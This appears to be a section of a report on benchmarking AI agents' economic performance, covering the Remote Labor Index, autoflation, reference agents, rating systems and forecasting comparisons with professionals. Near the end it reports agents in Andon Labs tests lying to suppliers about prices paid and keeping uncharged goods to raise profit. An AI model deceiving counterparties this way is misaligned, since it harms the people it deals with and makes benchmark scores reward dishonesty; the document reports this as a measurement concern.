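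*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went beyond programming, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals reported prices totalling $143,991 for these projects. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and was credited with $1,720. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed had cost $1,280 in total, and Grok's $858.

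Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much cheaper AI has made the whole bundle of projects. They call this autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of the bundle using the cheapest successful method for each project / cost of the bundle using only people)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200 when people did them. An AI completes the first for $20 and the second for $50 but fails at the third. The bundle then costs $20 + $50 + $1,200 = $1,270 instead of $2,000, so autoflation is 36.5%. The figure rises when AI can do more of the projects or do them more cheaply.

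The same three projects show why neither measure predicts earnings. The AI gets credit for $800, the old price of the two projects it completed. If rival agents could do them just as well and competition brought prices down to 10% above cost, clients would pay $77 for both and the agent would make a $7 profit. Autoflation is closer to what clients save than to what agents earn, and those amounts can move in opposite directions.

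Old prices also go out of date through inflation, which Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for. Clients may stop needing some of the jobs in the bundle, and the bundle will not include new kinds of work. The researchers also left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which many real jobs do. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on tests like this one. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

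In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects, about six times as many as Manus. The jobs and their prices were the same, but the new agents had a better setup: up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center did not report results for the older models with this setup, so the rise combines the effects of better models and a better setup. Running Opus 4.6, the previous leader at 4.2%, with the new setup would separate the two effects, as running A again in year 2 would.

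Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, or $36,000 across all 240. The roughly 38 projects it completed would have brought in about $22,800 at the average price of $600. The actual cost was below $36,000 because the Center set the limit high enough for most projects to finish within it. But a freelancer also has to pay for failed attempts, and the Remote Labor Index leaves the cost of failed attempts out of both the dollars earned and autoflation.

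### An old agent beside a new one

Running the same reference agent each year is the only one of these remedies that measures how the market itself changed. If reference agent A makes $50,000 in year 1 and $10,000 in year 2, the market became harder for agents like A, whatever the reasons. The method works in both live and simulated markets, but it has several practical problems.

The old agent may no longer be available, because developers withdraw old models and a tester can keep a copy only if the developer has published the files needed to run it. Access can also end during a test. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. Its first published score of 16.1% therefore covered only the completed projects, and would have been 14.6% if the missing ones had counted as failures.

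When a reference agent is retired, another can replace it if the two have run side by side at least once. Suppose B makes $30,000 more than A in year 2, and in year 3, after A is retired, a new agent C makes $25,000 more than B. Adding the two differences gives an estimated improvement of $55,000 from A to C. Statisticians link price indexes in the same way when shops stop selling a product. But each link adds error and comes from a different market, so a long chain gives only a rough estimate of the total improvement.

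Software around the agent changes too. If a retail website redesigns its order form and A can no longer fill it in, A's profit falls for a reason unrelated to competition. A tester could repair A's connection to the website without changing its model or instructions, but giving A better search or planning tools would make it a different agent.

Luck is harder to deal with. If an agent's profit typically varies by $30,000 from run to run, a tester needs about eight runs of each agent for a true gap of $30,000 between two agents to be twice its standard error. With real money, those 16 runs would tie up $1.6 million at $100,000 each. Running all 16 in one small market would also make the copies compete with one another, which would change the profits the tester wants to measure.

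The choice of reference agent can make the market look harsher than it is. If a tester picks A because it came first in year 1, A's $50,000 probably included some good luck, so A would tend to earn less in year 2 even if nothing else had changed. The tester can avoid this by choosing A before the year 1 test, or by running A again in year 1 and using only the new result.

A new agent also affects the old one if they compete directly. In Cournot's market, suppose B has a unit cost of $10, A and the two other sellers have a cost of $20, and all four sell side by side. B makes $576 a day and A makes $196, a gap of $380, partly because B has taken sales from A. If A ran in B's place, with three rivals at $20, it would make $256, which is $320 less than B. Yan and colleagues used this second kind of comparison, called matched replacement, in CEO Arena.

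Exact matched replacement is possible only in a simulation, because a real market never repeats the same month. In a live test, a tester could approximate it by randomly assigning A and B to different cities or product categories, then swapping them.

A single reference agent may also stop showing how hard the market is. Once competition has reduced A's profit to almost nothing, A may stop trading, and its score will then stay near zero however much harder the market becomes. A few reference agents of different strengths would remain useful for longer. The weakest could perhaps be Thompson sampling and the strongest last year's best agent.

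### Comparing agents with people

Forecasting contests compare AI with people who answer the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on its leaderboard. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score against the professionals in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

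| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The questions differ each season, but both teams get the same ones, so hard questions lower both teams' scores. This makes the gap between the teams much better than raw scores for comparing seasons. The gap nearly disappeared between mid-2025 and 2026, which is strong evidence that the best bots caught up with these professionals. The last change, from −1.3 to −0.3, could easily be luck.

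The mix of questions can still affect the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The bots and the professionals would tie on such questions regardless of their skill.

The gap also widened between late 2024 and mid-2025, while language models were improving. The professionals may have had a good season, or the questions may have suited them, so the bots had not necessarily become worse. Human performance also changes, and it will change more as people start to use AI themselves. If professionals and bots improved by the same amount, the gap would stay the same.

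The result also depends on which bots and which people take part. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far below the ten best bots. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The claim that AI matches professional forecasters is therefore fair for the two top teams, but not for a typical bot or the best person.

A money-earning test could use the same design by giving ten experienced traders or shopkeepers $100,000 each to do business with over the same months as the agents. This would cost much more than asking people for forecasts. The comparison would also be harder to interpret. Unlike forecasters, whose answers don't affect each other's accuracy, shopkeepers can lose sales to the agents. As with an old agent, the tester would have to keep the people and the agents apart or measure how much they affected each other.

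### What ranks and ratings leave out

A rank is even simpler to report, but it can change even if the agent's result stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September 2026 with $9,619. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, so Sol's unchanged balance could place it no higher than thirteenth. An agent that ranks first in 2026 may also differ enormously from one that ranks first in 2029.

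Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, show how far apart two agents are. In the Remote Labor Index, judges compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the better one. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that they choose the higher-rated agent's work. Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so Manus would be expected to win about 64% of comparisons between them. But an agent can have a clear lead in the ratings and still fail at almost every project. Manus completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard, and Gemini completed 0.8%.

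Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every agent's rating would leave all the odds the same, so a rating of 1,200 in one year may not mean the same as 1,200 in another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fix the human rating at 1,000. It is based on a set of finished projects, which stay the same, whereas Metaculus's forecasters can improve or start using AI. A rating of 1,000 should mean roughly the same in 2029 as in 2025, as long as the judges keep the same standards.

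One advantage of ranks is that they can stay accurate even when scores are badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, after adjusting it to agree with people on older models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The AI judge greatly overestimated how much work these models could do, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did.

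### A pass in 2026 and a failure in 2029

Suleyman's restated test has a fixed threshold, so its result doesn't depend on a rank or a rating. A pass in 2026 would show that $100,000 could become $1 million in that year's market, but it would not by itself show that the agent was skilled. Suppose an agent puts all its money into prediction-market shares that cost 10 cents each and pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is fair and enough shares are on offer, the agent has a 10% chance of passing without any skill. If ten agents make independent bets of this kind, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

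A pass on a money-earning test is much more convincing if the same agent repeats it, or if its accounts show thousands of profitable sales instead of one lucky bet. A working business would also show that the agent can find suppliers and satisfy customers. Even then, the result would only show that the agent could make money against its 2026 competitors.

Suppose an agent passes in 2026 with a gain of $900,000, and a newer agent fails in 2029 with a gain of $300,000. The meaning of this drop depends on how the 2026 agent does when a tester runs it again in 2029.

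| Gain of the 2026 agent in 2029 | Improvement in the agent | Change due to the market |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +$250,000 | −$850,000 |
| $300,000 | $0 | −$600,000 |
| $900,000 | −$600,000 | $0 |

The newer agent gets the same failing result in every row, but for different reasons. In the first row, it is much better than the old agent but faces a far harder market. In the last row, the market is as easy as before, and the newer agent is worse at making money.

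If the 2026 agent no longer exists, other evidence can narrow the possibilities. For example, a loss of skill would be unlikely if the newer agent easily beat the 2026 record in a fixed-market simulation. If a simple scripted seller made $30,000 in 2026 and lost money in 2029, that would suggest the market had become harder. Neither result would show exactly how much of the $600,000 to attribute to the market.

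The threshold also hides how much agents have improved. An agent that gains $850,000 fails and one that gains $900,000 passes, though the difference may be luck. If agents pass every year from 2026 to 2029, the results do not show whether the later ones could have made $2 million or $200 million. Reporting each agent's full gain would be more useful than reporting only whether it passed.

### What to record with each result

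Most of these comparisons fail because someone left out a fact that was easy to write down at the time. A report on a money-earning test should include:

- The dates of the runs, and the exact model, settings, tools and instructions. GPT-5.4's results in Bazaar show how much a single setting can matter.
- The number of rivals, who or what ran them, and whether they could react or improve during the test.
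- The amount of AI the agent used as well as what it cost, so that someone can recalculate the bill at another year's prices. Subscriptions and free credits belong here too.
- The reference agent's result in the same market, and whether it ran in the new agent's place or competed with it.
- The number of runs, including bankruptcies and unfinished runs, with the result of each one. A report of the single best run can make a lucky bet look like a good business.
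- The source of the profit, such as a new product, a cheaper supplier, arbitrage, collusion or deception.

The source of profit takes the most work to establish, because the accounts may not show it. Andon Labs found it by reading the agents' emails and reasoning. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that they had forgotten to charge for, while Astra never lied.

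The false quotes would look like good purchasing in the accounts. They will work on the simulated supplier in every run, so they can raise the score year after year. A real supplier that found out about them might refuse to deal with the agent again.
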